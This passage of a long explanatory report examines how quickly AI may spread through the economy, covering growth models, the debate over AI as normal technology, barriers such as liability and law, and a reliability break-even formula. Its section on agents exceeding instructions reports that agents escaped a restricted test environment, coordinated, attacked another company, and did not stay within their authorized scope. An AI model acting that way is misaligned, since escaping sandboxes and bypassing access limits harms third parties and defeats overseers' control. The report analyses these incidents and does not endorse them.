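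The example supports him on one point, since the team still had to reorganize even though AI wrote all the code. But the weekly cleanup was temporary, and it took only three people to work out the new arrangement. If other firms could copy what the team learned, or if later models needed less supervision, the adjustment might go much faster than the redesign of factories did.

### If AI supplies the skill

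Wei and Solingen asked whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and could drive its own diffusion. Ding did not address that question in his reply. He has come closest to it in the EIG interview, when the host, Cardiff Garcia, suggested that AI might make coding obsolete. Ding agreed that the useful skills could change. He said that adopting AI agents might be largely "an effective communication exercise" and might call for creativity and knowledge of the humanities, all of which are still skills that people would need to have.

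His mechanism depends on those skills being scarce. For UBS he defined the baseline as a developer who can take an open-source model, train it further on an industry's data, and show how it would fit into a company's workflow. If an AI system could do all of that reliably, the firm in Qinghai would not have to wait for a nearby university to train someone. The gap between 29 universities and 159 would then help little in predicting which country will adopt AI faster.

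Other parts of Ding's argument would still hold. A firm with paper records would have to digitize them, managers would have to be willing to pay for AI, and regulators could forbid its use. China trails on the first two, according to Ding. AI might also be worse at the other function of skill infrastructure, spreading knowledge between firms, because companies often keep what they have learned to themselves.

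How this would affect the balance of power between countries depends on who has access to the AI. If capable open-weight models supplied the engineering skill, countries with few engineers could catch up. Ding would then be right that invention brings little lasting advantage, but he would lose one of his main reasons for confidence in the United States. If only one country had such a system and did not share it, that country would control both the invention and the skill needed to spread it. Ding's premise that nobody can monopolize a general-purpose technology would then matter a great deal. A separate RAND report treats it as an open question whether rivals would eventually erode a lead in artificial general intelligence.

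### Power without economic diffusion

Ding's theory is about long-run economic growth, but countries can also gain power in other ways. The United States built nuclear weapons in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Both countries became far more dangerous to attack, although the weapons did not make their farms or factories more productive. The Soviet Union would be hard to explain if the theory were extended to power in general, because it spread civilian technologies badly, as Ding says, yet was one of two superpowers for four decades.

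Ding argues that military technology often spreads slowly too. His research on electricity found that armed forces took decades to benefit, mainly in communication, transportation and logistics. AI that plans supply routes could well follow the same course. AI that finds flaws in the software running a rival's power grid is closer to the nuclear case, because a small group of specialists could use it. Ding sees some validity in the worry that China's government would get early access to such a system if a Chinese company built one, but he is not convinced that it would help attackers more than defenders. Defenders would still depend on diffusion, because a hospital with old software stays exposed until someone there installs the fix.

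## Economic models of AI that replaces labor

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, modeled how productivity statistics go wrong when national accounts miss the cost of reorganizing.

Suppose 100 employees produce 100 units a year, and their employer assigns ten of them to redesign how the firm works. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The redesign is valuable, but statisticians do not count it as output. A few years later, it allows the same number of employees to make 120 units, and measured productivity rises by a third from its low point. Statisticians do not count the redesign as an input either, so they credit the whole gain to productivity. They therefore underestimate productivity growth early on and overestimate it later, and a graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J.

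Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures once they counted the hidden investment tied to computer hardware and software. The gap had been 11.3% at the end of 2004, according to a 2018 version of the paper, so firms were apparently still building up this capital decades after they began buying computers. The 2018 version also estimated the effect of AI, which was then "small but growing".

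The J-curve describes how measured productivity changes if firms have to reorganize to use a new technology. It doesn't show that AI will require as much reorganization as computers did. If AI were a drop-in remote worker that firms could use without reorganizing, they would make little unmeasured investment and measured productivity would hardly dip.

### Restrepo's two transitions

Economists usually model AI that replaces workers by listing tasks and letting firms assign each one to a person or a machine. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, uses such a model to study an economy with artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that can do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power. This includes physical work, which AI would do by controlling machines. Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

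In his model, each task has a cost in computing power, and a firm gives the task to AI when

computing power needed × price of computing power < cost of a worker

If a translator costs $40 an hour and AI needs $100 of computing power to do the same work, the firm keeps the translator until the price of computing falls by 60%.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential to growth. Unless people or machines keep doing more of it, either growth stops or the work becomes enormously valuable. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while the economy grows, without becoming much more expensive. He suggests that hospitality, literature and academic economics may be supplementary.

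AI eventually does all bottleneck work, because the value of any such task left to people would keep rising until it was worth using computing power to do it. People may keep some supplementary work, but nobody can earn more than the cost of the computing power that would replace them. The economy then grows as fast as its stock of computing power, and workers' share of income shrinks toward zero.

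How abruptly this happens depends on what is scarce:

- **Computing power is scarce.** AI systems can already do the work, but firms hand over tasks only as computing becomes cheap enough, starting with those that need the least. Workers leave each task gradually, and wages change smoothly.
- **AI capability is the constraint.** Computing power is plentiful, and firms are waiting for an AI system that can do the task. When one appears, they adopt it immediately. Employment in that task drops at once, and wages can fall suddenly.

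He thinks the real path could combine the two. In his slides for *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo adds that a few very valuable applications could use so much computing power that they keep AI out of the rest of the economy.

Firms in this model pay only for computing when they adopt AI. They do not have to retrain anyone, clean up their records, redesign jobs or wait for a regulator. Restrepo therefore assumes that firms adopt AI quickly, so the abrupt transition is not evidence that they would. Leaving out these steps is reasonable for his main subject, the very long run. His gradual transition is more informative about diffusion, because it shows that AI could spread slowly even if no organization resisted it.

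In *Discussion*, a published response to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that Restrepo takes the growth of computing power for granted. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Better algorithms have made up for some of this slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have, but algorithms eventually reach theoretical limits too. If progress in both hardware and algorithms slowed, people might remain cheaper than AI for many tasks that AI could do.

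Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already perform. It estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. At that rate, costs fall about a thousandfold in ten years, so automating some of these tasks must have started out thousands of times too expensive. One possible reason is that a small business would have to pay for an entire system to save only a few minutes of work a day. A general model could spread its costs over millions of customers, so the estimate may not apply to language models.

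They also question Restrepo's assumption that doubling labor and computing power doubles output. Scarce minerals might prevent this, and people want different things as they get richer. They think another of his assumptions is stronger than necessary, because AI could sustain growth without doing every task, as long as it could do enough of them for output to keep rising.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

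Until AI can do all the bottleneck work, the bottleneck tasks it can't do limit total output. How much they limit it depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. The elasticity is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when the inputs' relative price changes by 1%. When it is below 1, economists call the inputs complements.

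Suppose AI makes 80% of tasks ten times faster, the other 20% take as long as before, and everyone keeps working on the same tasks. If all tasks mattered equally at the start, output is multiplied by

(0.8 × 10^r + 0.2)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, and output rises to 1/(0.08 + 0.2), or about 3.6 times its old level. If the fast tasks became instantaneous, the 0.08 would disappear and output would reach 1/0.2, or 5 times its old level. It could never go higher.

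At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes 10^0.8, or about 6.3, and the gain in output has no ceiling. Making the same tasks a thousand times faster would multiply output by about 250.

These results change if AI replaces workers and they move to the remaining tasks. The last column below assumes that AI alone does 80% of the tasks, with ten times the previous output, and that all the displaced workers move to the other 20%, which then have five times as many workers.

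| Elasticity | 80% of tasks ten times faster, nobody moves | Ceiling if those tasks become instantaneous | AI does those tasks alone, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 5 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 6.3 | none | 8.7 |
| 4 | 7.9 | none | 8.9 |

The elasticity makes a fourfold difference to the result if nobody changes occupation, but if everyone can, it hardly matters for a gain of this size, and the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 rises from 5 to 25. The second case is extreme, since it treats a displaced accountant as a fully competent electrician. Even so, it means that how quickly people change occupations could matter as much as any feature of the AI.

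### Two estimates for a third of the economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call tasks "weak links" and estimate how much GDP would rise if AI could do an unlimited amount of some kinds of work while everything else stayed the same. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, and an unlimited supply of it would raise GDP by only about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5. Cognitive work that a remote employee could do accounts for roughly a third of GDP, and an unlimited supply of it would raise GDP by less than 20% at their preferred elasticity of 0.3.

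Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI trends, considered almost the same share of the economy and concluded that GDP would at least double. It used the language model GPT-4o to classify the tasks in American occupations and found that people could do 34% of them remotely. It assumed that AI multiplied the remote workforce by 100 to 1,000 and that half of the displaced remote workers moved to other tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, GDP roughly doubles. At an elasticity of 10, it grows more than tenfold, and Epoch AI considers this optimistic case more likely.

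By the formula above, with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited remote work multiplies output by 1.5 if no displaced workers move and by about 1.9 if half of them do. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, output would rise by a factor of about 1.5 if half of them moved. Moving workers therefore raises output somewhat, but a tenfold increase requires a high elasticity.

Epoch AI bases its high estimate partly on the pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to remote work in 2020, yet GDP fell by only about 9%, and much of that fall could have come from people who stopped working altogether. This is weak evidence about substitution between tasks, such as whether more bookkeeping can make up for a shortage of nurses, because bookkeepers do the same tasks at home as in an office.

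Epoch AI acknowledges this interpretation but replies that it would increase the share of work that is remote, so automating that work would still have a very large effect. However, a larger share does not remove the ceiling. If half of all tasks were remote and the elasticity were 0.5, output would rise about threefold, even if half of the displaced workers moved to non-remote tasks.

Its other evidence comes from research on skilled and unskilled labor. A review of 682 estimates of the elasticity found that most fall between 1 and 3, and that the true figure might be near 4 after correcting for publication bias. However, skilled and unskilled workers can often do some of the same tasks, so one group can be easy to replace with the other even when a task that both can do is impossible to skip.

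The low estimate of the elasticity is also uncertain, and Jones and Tonetti repeat their historical calculations with values from 0.1 to 0.5. The right elasticity probably depends on how much time firms have to adjust. A hospital cannot do without anesthetists this year, but over twenty years new drugs might replace some operations. If so, a low elasticity partly reflects the time firms take to reorganize, and calculations that use it already include some of the delay that the slow-diffusion model describes.

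### Growth as machines take over more tasks

The estimates so far assume a fixed set of tasks that AI can do. Jones and Tonetti let that set grow. Firms in their model automate a task as soon as a machine becomes cheaper than a person, with no delay and no cost of reorganizing. When machines improve gradually, firms switch when the two costs are equal, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gains come later, because the machines doing the task improve faster than people do.

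A technology's effects can therefore lag behind its use even if adopting it costs nothing. There would be no such lag if a new AI model could suddenly do a task for a tenth of the wage, because the employer would save money from the first day.

By their estimates, American businesses would have lost at least 87% of their growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 if they had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving their existing machines.

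Jones and Tonetti then simulate two scenarios. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. This result is better read as evidence that growth would run into limits outside the model than as a forecast.

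These figures are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti obtained an important input by asking ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated each year, a measurement they call "heroic". In their baseline, machines across private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

The historical data also reflect when firms automated tasks, which may have been long after they first could. The first simulation may therefore include past adoption delays, even though the model has no equation for them. Someone who thinks AI will avoid those delays has little reason to accept the simulation's timetable.

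*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other (2026)*, an essay about an earlier version of the paper, attributes much of the disagreement over growth to economists' belief that weak links are a serious constraint. The two simulations differ instead in how fast machines improve, and that difference alone is enough to produce modest growth in one and explosive growth in the other.

### GATE and the cost of building quickly

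*GATE* (2025) is a larger model from Epoch AI. Anyone can run it online with their own assumptions, so it has no single forecast. In the model, investment in chips and research increases the supply of computing power, which allows AI to do more tasks, beginning with the simplest. The economy then produces more and can invest some of the extra output in AI.

Once AI can do every task, the economy can build more labor the same way it builds more machines. This feedback can make growth accelerate, although in models of this kind growth often levels off after full automation.

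Its designers include a penalty for building quickly. The cost of adding to the stock of machines and buildings is

new capital + a × (new capital)² / (2 × existing capital)

where *a* is a period of time that the user can adjust. If it is one year, an economy that doubles its capital stock within a year pays 50% more than the basic price. A similar penalty applies to computing hardware. These are costs of construction, and the model contains no corresponding cost for changing how a firm works.

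*GATE* also has no firms that could resist change. A benevolent planner decides how much the whole economy invests and where people work. By default, displaced workers move instantly to the remaining tasks, an assumption *GATE* describes as relatively aggressive. In the alternative setting, nobody ever moves. The model has no regulation, and physical tasks differ from cognitive ones only in complexity. These choices mostly favor rapid change, but AI in the model does not speed up research outside AI itself, which favors slower change.

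### Why firms might automate in jumps

In models like these, a firm can automate one task without affecting how well people do the others. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study work in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the rest. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Suppose a worker makes a product by doing ten tasks, each at 95% quality, and the product's quality is the quality of all ten tasks multiplied together, or about 60%. A machine then takes over one task and does it worse than the worker, at 80% quality. The worker now has more time for the other nine tasks and might do them at 98%, which would raise the product's quality to about 67%.

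With the same numbers, a machine at 71% quality would make the product slightly worse, and one at 72% would make it slightly better. AI could improve steadily for years without any firm using it for this task, and then many firms could adopt it at about the same time. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may also have to automate several tasks together, because automating one changes how much they gain from automating the others. Low adoption is therefore a poor guide to later adoption. Laboratory tests can help estimate the success rate at which handing over a real task becomes worthwhile.

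Gans and Goldfarb also conclude that partial automation can raise workers' income, because the tasks left to people become more valuable. Indexes that count how many of a worker's tasks AI could perform will therefore overstate job losses.

### New firms and the missing cost of reorganizing

Some economic models assume slow adoption. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, multiplies the share of tasks that AI could do by an S-shaped adoption curve. In a middle case, AI could eventually do 60% of tasks and firms use it for at most 80% of those, so AI does at most 48% of all tasks. Chen uses the model as a stress test: if adoption is fast enough, displaced workers may cut their spending before the economy creates new work for them, which could cause a crisis. The speed of adoption is an input, so the model cannot predict how quickly firms will adopt AI.

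| Model | What holds AI back | Slow adoption by firms |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Need for hidden investment | Need assumed, its effect on statistics derived |
| Restrepo | Scarce computing power or missing capability | Derived from the cost of computing, cost of reorganizing left out |
| Jones and Tonetti | Weak links | Left out, though past delays may affect the data |
| Epoch AI on remote work | Tasks that need physical presence | Left out, wide use assumed |
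| *GATE* | Construction costs and remaining tasks | Left out |
| Gans and Goldfarb | Interdependent tasks | Delay until quality is high enough derived |
| Chen | Adoption curve | Assumed |

None of these models includes a new firm taking customers from an established one that is slow to change. Jones and Tonetti use a representative firm with no existing habits or equipment to protect, and the planner in GATE has no competitors. Yet the slow-diffusion model is largely about established firms. If a new accounting company organized around AI could charge 30% less, clients might leave older companies before those companies finished reorganizing.

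Electrification somewhat supports this idea, since new factories were the easiest places to install unit drive. Gans and Goldfarb's result also seems to favor new firms, which could automate a whole group of tasks at once without changing anyone's existing job.

New firms would not eliminate the delay. They do not have to convert an old organization, but they still have to work out how to run the new one and acquire customers, licenses, data and a reputation. If new firms started with 0.1% of a market and doubled their sales every year, they would need nine years to reach half of it. They could probably do this sooner in translation or bookkeeping than in hospitals or electricity supply, where buildings and regulators protect the existing providers.

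Rapid change throughout the economy therefore requires several conditions to hold at once. AI must be able to do nearly all the essential tasks, or displaced workers must be able to move quickly to the rest. Computing power must be cheap and plentiful. Existing firms must be able to reorganize easily, or new firms must be able to replace those that can't. If even one of these conditions fails badly, change will be slow. Slow growth in the whole economy is therefore easier to explain than fast growth, but any one occupation is much less protected. AI could take over most translation within a year or two while slow change in hospitals and construction limited GDP growth.

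Weak links may not delay the dangers of AI in the same way. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they could even make those dangers arrive sooner, because breaking one link can be enough to damage a whole chain.

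## Arguments about AI that arranges its own adoption

Most economic models of AI either leave out the cost of reorganizing a firm or take it as given. Some AI researchers think AI agents could spare firms much of that cost by doing the installation themselves. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of this argument in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*.

Aschenbrenner accepted that the chatbots of 2024 were hard to put to use. A firm had to build software around them, and its staff had to supply background that any colleague would already know. He expected developers to remove these obstacles by about 2027 and called the resulting AI system a "drop-in remote worker". It would learn from a company's documents and messages as a new employee does, work on a project for weeks, and use the same computer programs as everyone else.

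Aschenbrenner also predicted that AI's economic effect could come in a jump. Fitting a weak model into a firm takes much more labor than fitting in an AI that can act as a remote worker, so the better system might arrive before firms had finished installing the worse one. Light use of AI in offices today is therefore consistent with his view as well as with the slow-diffusion model. A better test of his view is whether the human hours needed to get AI working in a given kind of office fall with each new generation of models.

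Agents could speed adoption further if they also did the complementary work that people do now. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, reports that OpenAI employs "Forward Deployed Engineers", who have worked with the machinery maker John Deere and directly with farmers. Detroit Edison had a limited number of engineers to send out. If an agent could do the engineer's job, its developer could run as many copies as its computing power allowed, and every copy could use what one of them had learned about a common accounting package. This is the strongest part of the case for fast diffusion, because none of the historical precedents had anything like it.

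Aschenbrenner also argued that if AI developers put agents to work on AI research, they might make a decade's progress in algorithms within a year, even without ordinary firms adopting AI. Developers have begun to use their own systems this way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's staff moving from writing code themselves to using agents that can write entire files. But a hospital would still have to adopt the better agents that faster research produced, so the argument depends on how many of the hospital's barriers a much better agent could remove.

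### Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor think better AI would leave most of the barriers in place. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they predict that transformative effects will take decades even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. Narayanan listed what slows each stage in his World Bank presentation, *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | What slows it |
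|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Unreliable abilities, and the need to learn from real use |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Time to learn the product, and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence on safety-critical work is a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still rely on statistical techniques that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, because complicated models can fail in ways that testers do not anticipate. The medical software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two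 thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

The sepsis tool is a good reason for hospitals to be cautious. The list of 50 uses is weaker evidence, since people may also keep using old formulas because complicated ones predict human behavior little better. Neither example is strong evidence about agents, and a capable agent might have noticed the problem with the antibiotics.

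A more general limit is that AI has to learn some kinds of work by doing them. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Companies improved self-driving cars through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and updating the software, but this took more than two decades because they had to show that each version was safe before putting it on more roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most high-stakes work to resemble driving. They add that organizations leave much of what they know unwritten and may refuse to share sensitive data, so AI may have to learn separately in each industry or even each firm. This is a direct problem for the idea that copies of an agent will pool what they learn, because the copies can do so only if customers allow it.

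Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. An agent might know how to reorganize an insurer's claims department but have no authority to reassign a clerk. They think people can keep very capable AI under control by limiting its power, for instance with the computer-security rule of "least privilege", which gives a program only the access it needs for its task. They expect businesses to want such limits, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be profitable.

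Competition could weaken these controls. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that requiring a person to approve every action usually fails, because the person starts approving actions without scrutiny or the firm loses to a less careful rival. They prefer auditing and monitoring, but a firm under pressure might cut those too. Their answer is regulation, and they cite the self-driving company Cruise, which took more risks than its competitor Waymo and fell behind partly because it lost its license.

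### Replies and revisions

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied to the essay for the AI Futures Project. He thinks the disagreement depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and was surprised that the essay barely mentioned it. In September 2025, *AI as Normal Technology* answered that the obstacles lie outside the AI system, so an AI cannot overcome them by improving its own design.

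Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Alexander about how far AI can exceed human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, because much of what happens is unpredictable. Alexander objects that evolution never selected humans for forecasting, so they are unlikely to be close to the best possible performance. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that human ability depends more on tools than on biology, and that AI is one of those tools. The disagreement matters for adoption because a plan to reorganize a company is partly a forecast. If nobody can predict how 5,000 employees will react to a new system, even a brilliant planner will have to try the system to find out.

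Other critics accept the economic argument but are not reassured about danger. The journalist Derek Thompson took this position in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), an essay about whether AI is "normal". Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, replied that they had made separate arguments about jobs and misuse. Slow diffusion protects jobs, but an attacker does not have to wait for an organization to adopt anything, so their case on misuse depends on whether society can strengthen its defenses. Another critic, oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, attributes the popularity of Kapoor and Narayanan's original essay mainly to people wanting it to be true, and admits to wanting the same.

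Narayanan and Kapoor have since qualified their thesis. In 2025 they said it applied even to AI that improved itself, but they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if developers built such AI. Narayanan (2026) stated the qualification more prominently in *What will be left for us to work on?*, writing that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, perhaps through recursive self-improvement.

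He still doubts that anything a company achieves in a laboratory could suddenly put everyone out of work. "Recursive self-improvement" could mean anything from automated trial and error over a model's settings to replacing all the world's AI researchers. He expects near-term versions to improve speed and efficiency, which are easy to measure, more than creativity. He also thinks today's models could already transform the economy, given a couple of decades of work on reliability, integration and regulation. If he is right, better models should do little to speed up adoption, whereas Aschenbrenner's argument implies they should speed it up a great deal.

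Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis as much a prescription as a prediction, since it relies on societies choosing to keep people accountable for what AI does. If a government chose otherwise, diffusion could be faster than they expect, even if the technology developed as they predicted.

### Barriers inside the firm

Software integration is the barrier that better agents seem most likely to remove. Agents can write the code that connects two systems, and they may not need much of that code if they can operate ordinary programs. UCLA Anderson Review's *Your Remote Job May Help AI Replace You* describes Gregor Schubert's finding that firms that embraced remote work early are adopting AI faster than their peers and relying less on new remote hires. These firms may have made much of the complementary investment before the AI arrived, though they may also just be quick to adopt technology in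 general.

Someone still has to specify what the software should do. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not disclosed how many attempts it took to write.

**Data access** is partly a technical problem, and better agents would shrink that part. They could read scanned invoices, reconcile inconsistent records, and interview employees about unwritten procedures. But employees who expect the agent to replace them have little reason to explain their jobs well. Better agents also would not change who has the right to see a patient's file or a client's contract.

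**Staff skills** can quickly become unnecessary when a developer redesigns the product. Almost a year after ChatGPT began offering "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day. AI as Normal Technology presents this as evidence that use lags behind access. But use of the thinking models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began selecting the model automatically, even though users had not learned anything new.

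Supervision is harder to eliminate. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, cite the programmer Simon Willison, who is mentally exhausted by 11 a.m. from overseeing coding agents. This barrier could shrink a lot if agents became more reliable and needed less oversight, but agents that only became faster would give their supervisors more to check.

The delay from **workflow redesign** would also shrink, but by less than the fast case requires. Narayanan and Kapoor divide software engineering into deciding what to build, executing the plan, and delivering a product that the team can answer for. They cite research on 100,000 developers, in which agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases. They conclude that AI has compressed the middle stage and that better models will not compress the other two.

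This conclusion is too strong. The gap could also exist because teams had not yet reorganized around their agents. Working out what customers need is also partly research that an agent could do. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people will delegate more decisions over time, but expect people to move on to harder ones. Their argument is stronger for decisions that involve conflicts of interest. If the sales and finance departments want different things from a new system, an agent can describe the options, but a manager with authority over both still has to choose. A new firm with few departments would have fewer such conflicts to settle.

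### Trust, liability and law

A better agent reduces the **trust and liability** problem only as fast as it builds a track record. Narayanan thinks that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes situations, and running without a person in control. Better reliability would relax this limit, but employers and insurers would need evidence that the agent is reliable.

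The time needed to gather that evidence depends on the work. Thousands of copies of a billing agent could process a million invoices in a week, and customers would soon complain about the wrong ones. An agent that approves mortgages might need years to show that it chose well, however many copies ran, because borrowers take years to default. Liability also requires someone an injured customer can sue. A developer could accept liability and insure itself, which would remove much of the barrier for its customers, but the developer would probably want the same evidence first.

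**Law** mostly remains a barrier. An agent can prepare a drug application overnight, but Narayanan notes that clinical trials often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. Some laws forbid useful applications of AI. Faster paperwork could even increase delays. Narayanan observes that AI has made lawsuits easier to file, which creates more work for lawyers and presumably for courts. Legislators could shorten some procedures, and might do so because of rivalry with other countries, but that would be a political decision. American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernizing are obvious.

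Fast adoption is therefore most plausible for work inside a single firm that already has digital records, where people can check results within days and no law requires a human. Bookkeeping for a small online shop fits this description much better than prescribing medicine.

### Physical equipment and the industrial explosion

**Physical equipment** appears to be the barrier that intelligence could do least about. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research organization Forethought, challenged that view in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They described three stages:

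1. AI directs human workers, so that people without training can do skilled physical jobs. Davidson and Hadshar argue that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the workers and build factories that make more robots. With existing physical technology and AI doing all the thinking, they estimate that the stock of robots and factories could double about once a year.
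3. Microscopic machines eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

Aschenbrenner expected a similar sequence, in which factories would go from human management to AI management of human workers and then to robots.

Even if the number of robots doubled every year, one million robots would take ten years to become a billion. A larger starting stock or faster doubling would shorten this, but otherwise the automation of physical work would lag well behind that of office work.

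The first stage could affect the economy sooner because it uses existing people and equipment, but a tenfold increase looks hard to reach that way. Early adopters of unit drive who reported results often gained only 20% to 30%. AI might find larger improvements, but most of a tenfold increase would probably have to come from new machines, which must first be built.

Skeptics doubt that the other inputs would keep up, since minerals may be scarce and construction costs more the faster it goes. Robots also share a problem that Narayanan and Kapoor identified in self-driving cars, which is that they have to learn in places where mistakes injure people. Simulation could reduce the real-world practice they need, and AI could make factory design much faster. AI would do less to speed up mining, construction, or local decisions about where power lines may go.

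### Agents that exceed their instructions

An agent can arrange its own adoption only if it has broad access and freedom to act. Several incidents in 2026 gave firms reasons to withhold both. During a security test that summer, OpenAI's agents escaped from a restricted environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Mounk says the agents coordinated with one another while they searched the internet for help with the test.

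OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and announced a broader pause in September after further incidents. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

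Jerry Kaplan, the AI expert whom Mounk interviewed, does not think such incidents make human extinction likely. But a bank can agree with him and still refuse to give an agent access to its accounts. To install itself, an agent has to work around outdated software and missing records. It also has to respect deliberate access restrictions, even when it could bypass them. Until firms trust agents to tell the two kinds of obstacle apart, they are likely to grant permissions too narrow for an agent to reorganize a department. Greater capability could then slow adoption if agents became better at bypassing restrictions before they became better at respecting them.

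The pauses fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can limit an AI system's power however capable it is. They fit less well with the expectation that businesses will impose adequate controls because mistakes are expensive. OpenAI tightened its controls only after its agents had attacked another company.

The delay also affected AI laboratories. OpenAI's September pause covered training and some internal use of its most capable models, so it interrupted the kind of work that Aschenbrenner expected would make slow adoption elsewhere irrelevant. Shelving a release has a wider effect because it delays every potential customer at once. Statistics on adoption lags would not include that delay, because the lag begins only when a technology becomes available.

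However, the August pause lasted weeks, while the slow-diffusion model predicts that adoption will take decades. Developers have a strong commercial incentive to fix the problem, and customers might soon give wide permissions to an agent that reliably stayed within its scope. Even before the problem is fixed, a less cautious developer could offer the kind of agent its rivals had held back, and some firms would probably use it despite the risk.

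## Laboratory tests of how reliable AI must be to replace a worker

A firm can save money by replacing a person with AI that makes more mistakes, as long as the AI is cheap enough to make up for them. How many extra mistakes the firm can accept depends on how much each one costs. In some jobs AI would save money even if it failed half the time, while in others it has to be nearly as reliable as the person.

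### The reliability threshold

Suppose a person does a task for a cost *h* and gets it right with probability *q*. AI does it for a cost *a* and gets it right with probability *p*. Each failure that nobody catches costs the firm *L*, which includes refunds, repairs and lost customers. The average cost of one task is then

person: h + (1 − q) × L

AI that nobody checks: a + (1 − p) × L

and the AI is cheaper when

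p > q − (h − a)/L

The right-hand side is the reliability threshold.

Suppose a person costs $100 per task and succeeds 98% of the time, while AI costs $5 per task. If an error costs $200, AI breaks even with the person at a success rate of 98% − 95/200, or 50.5%. If an error costs $10,000, it breaks even at about 97%.

When errors are expensive, making AI cheaper barely lowers the reliability it needs to replace a worker. At $10,000 an error, making the AI free would lower this threshold by only 0.05 percentage points. The worker's error rate matters far more. If the worker succeeded only 90% of the time, the threshold would fall to about 89%.

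The same formula implies that an AI is worth using unchecked only if an error costs less than (h − a)/(q − p). With these prices, that limit is about $200, or twice what the person costs, for AI that succeeds half the time. It rises to about $530 at 80% success and about $3,200 at 95%.

### When a person checks the work

Most firms would not choose between a person and unsupervised AI. They could have someone check the AI's work and redo whatever is wrong. Let *c* be the cost of a check, *d* the share of failures it catches, and *H* the average cost of having a person do the task, errors included. Then

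checked AI: a + c + (1 − p) × [d × H + (1 − d) × L]

Checked AI beats the person when this total is below *H*. It beats unchecked AI when

c < (1 − p) × d × (L − H)

or in other words when a check costs less than it saves on average.

If a check costs $20 and catches 90% of failures, the earlier example gives these success rates:

| | Error costs $200 | Error costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked AI beats the person | above 30% | above 78% |
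| Unchecked AI beats the person | above 50.5% | above 97% |
| Checking stops being worth its cost | above 77% | above 99.8% |

When errors are expensive, the firm can start using AI at 78% reliability instead of 97%. At 80%, each task needs about $38 of human work, mostly checking, down from $100. But the firm keeps its checkers until the AI reaches 99.8%, long after it has become more reliable than the person it replaced. AI could therefore replace most of the human work in such a job years before it replaced all of it.

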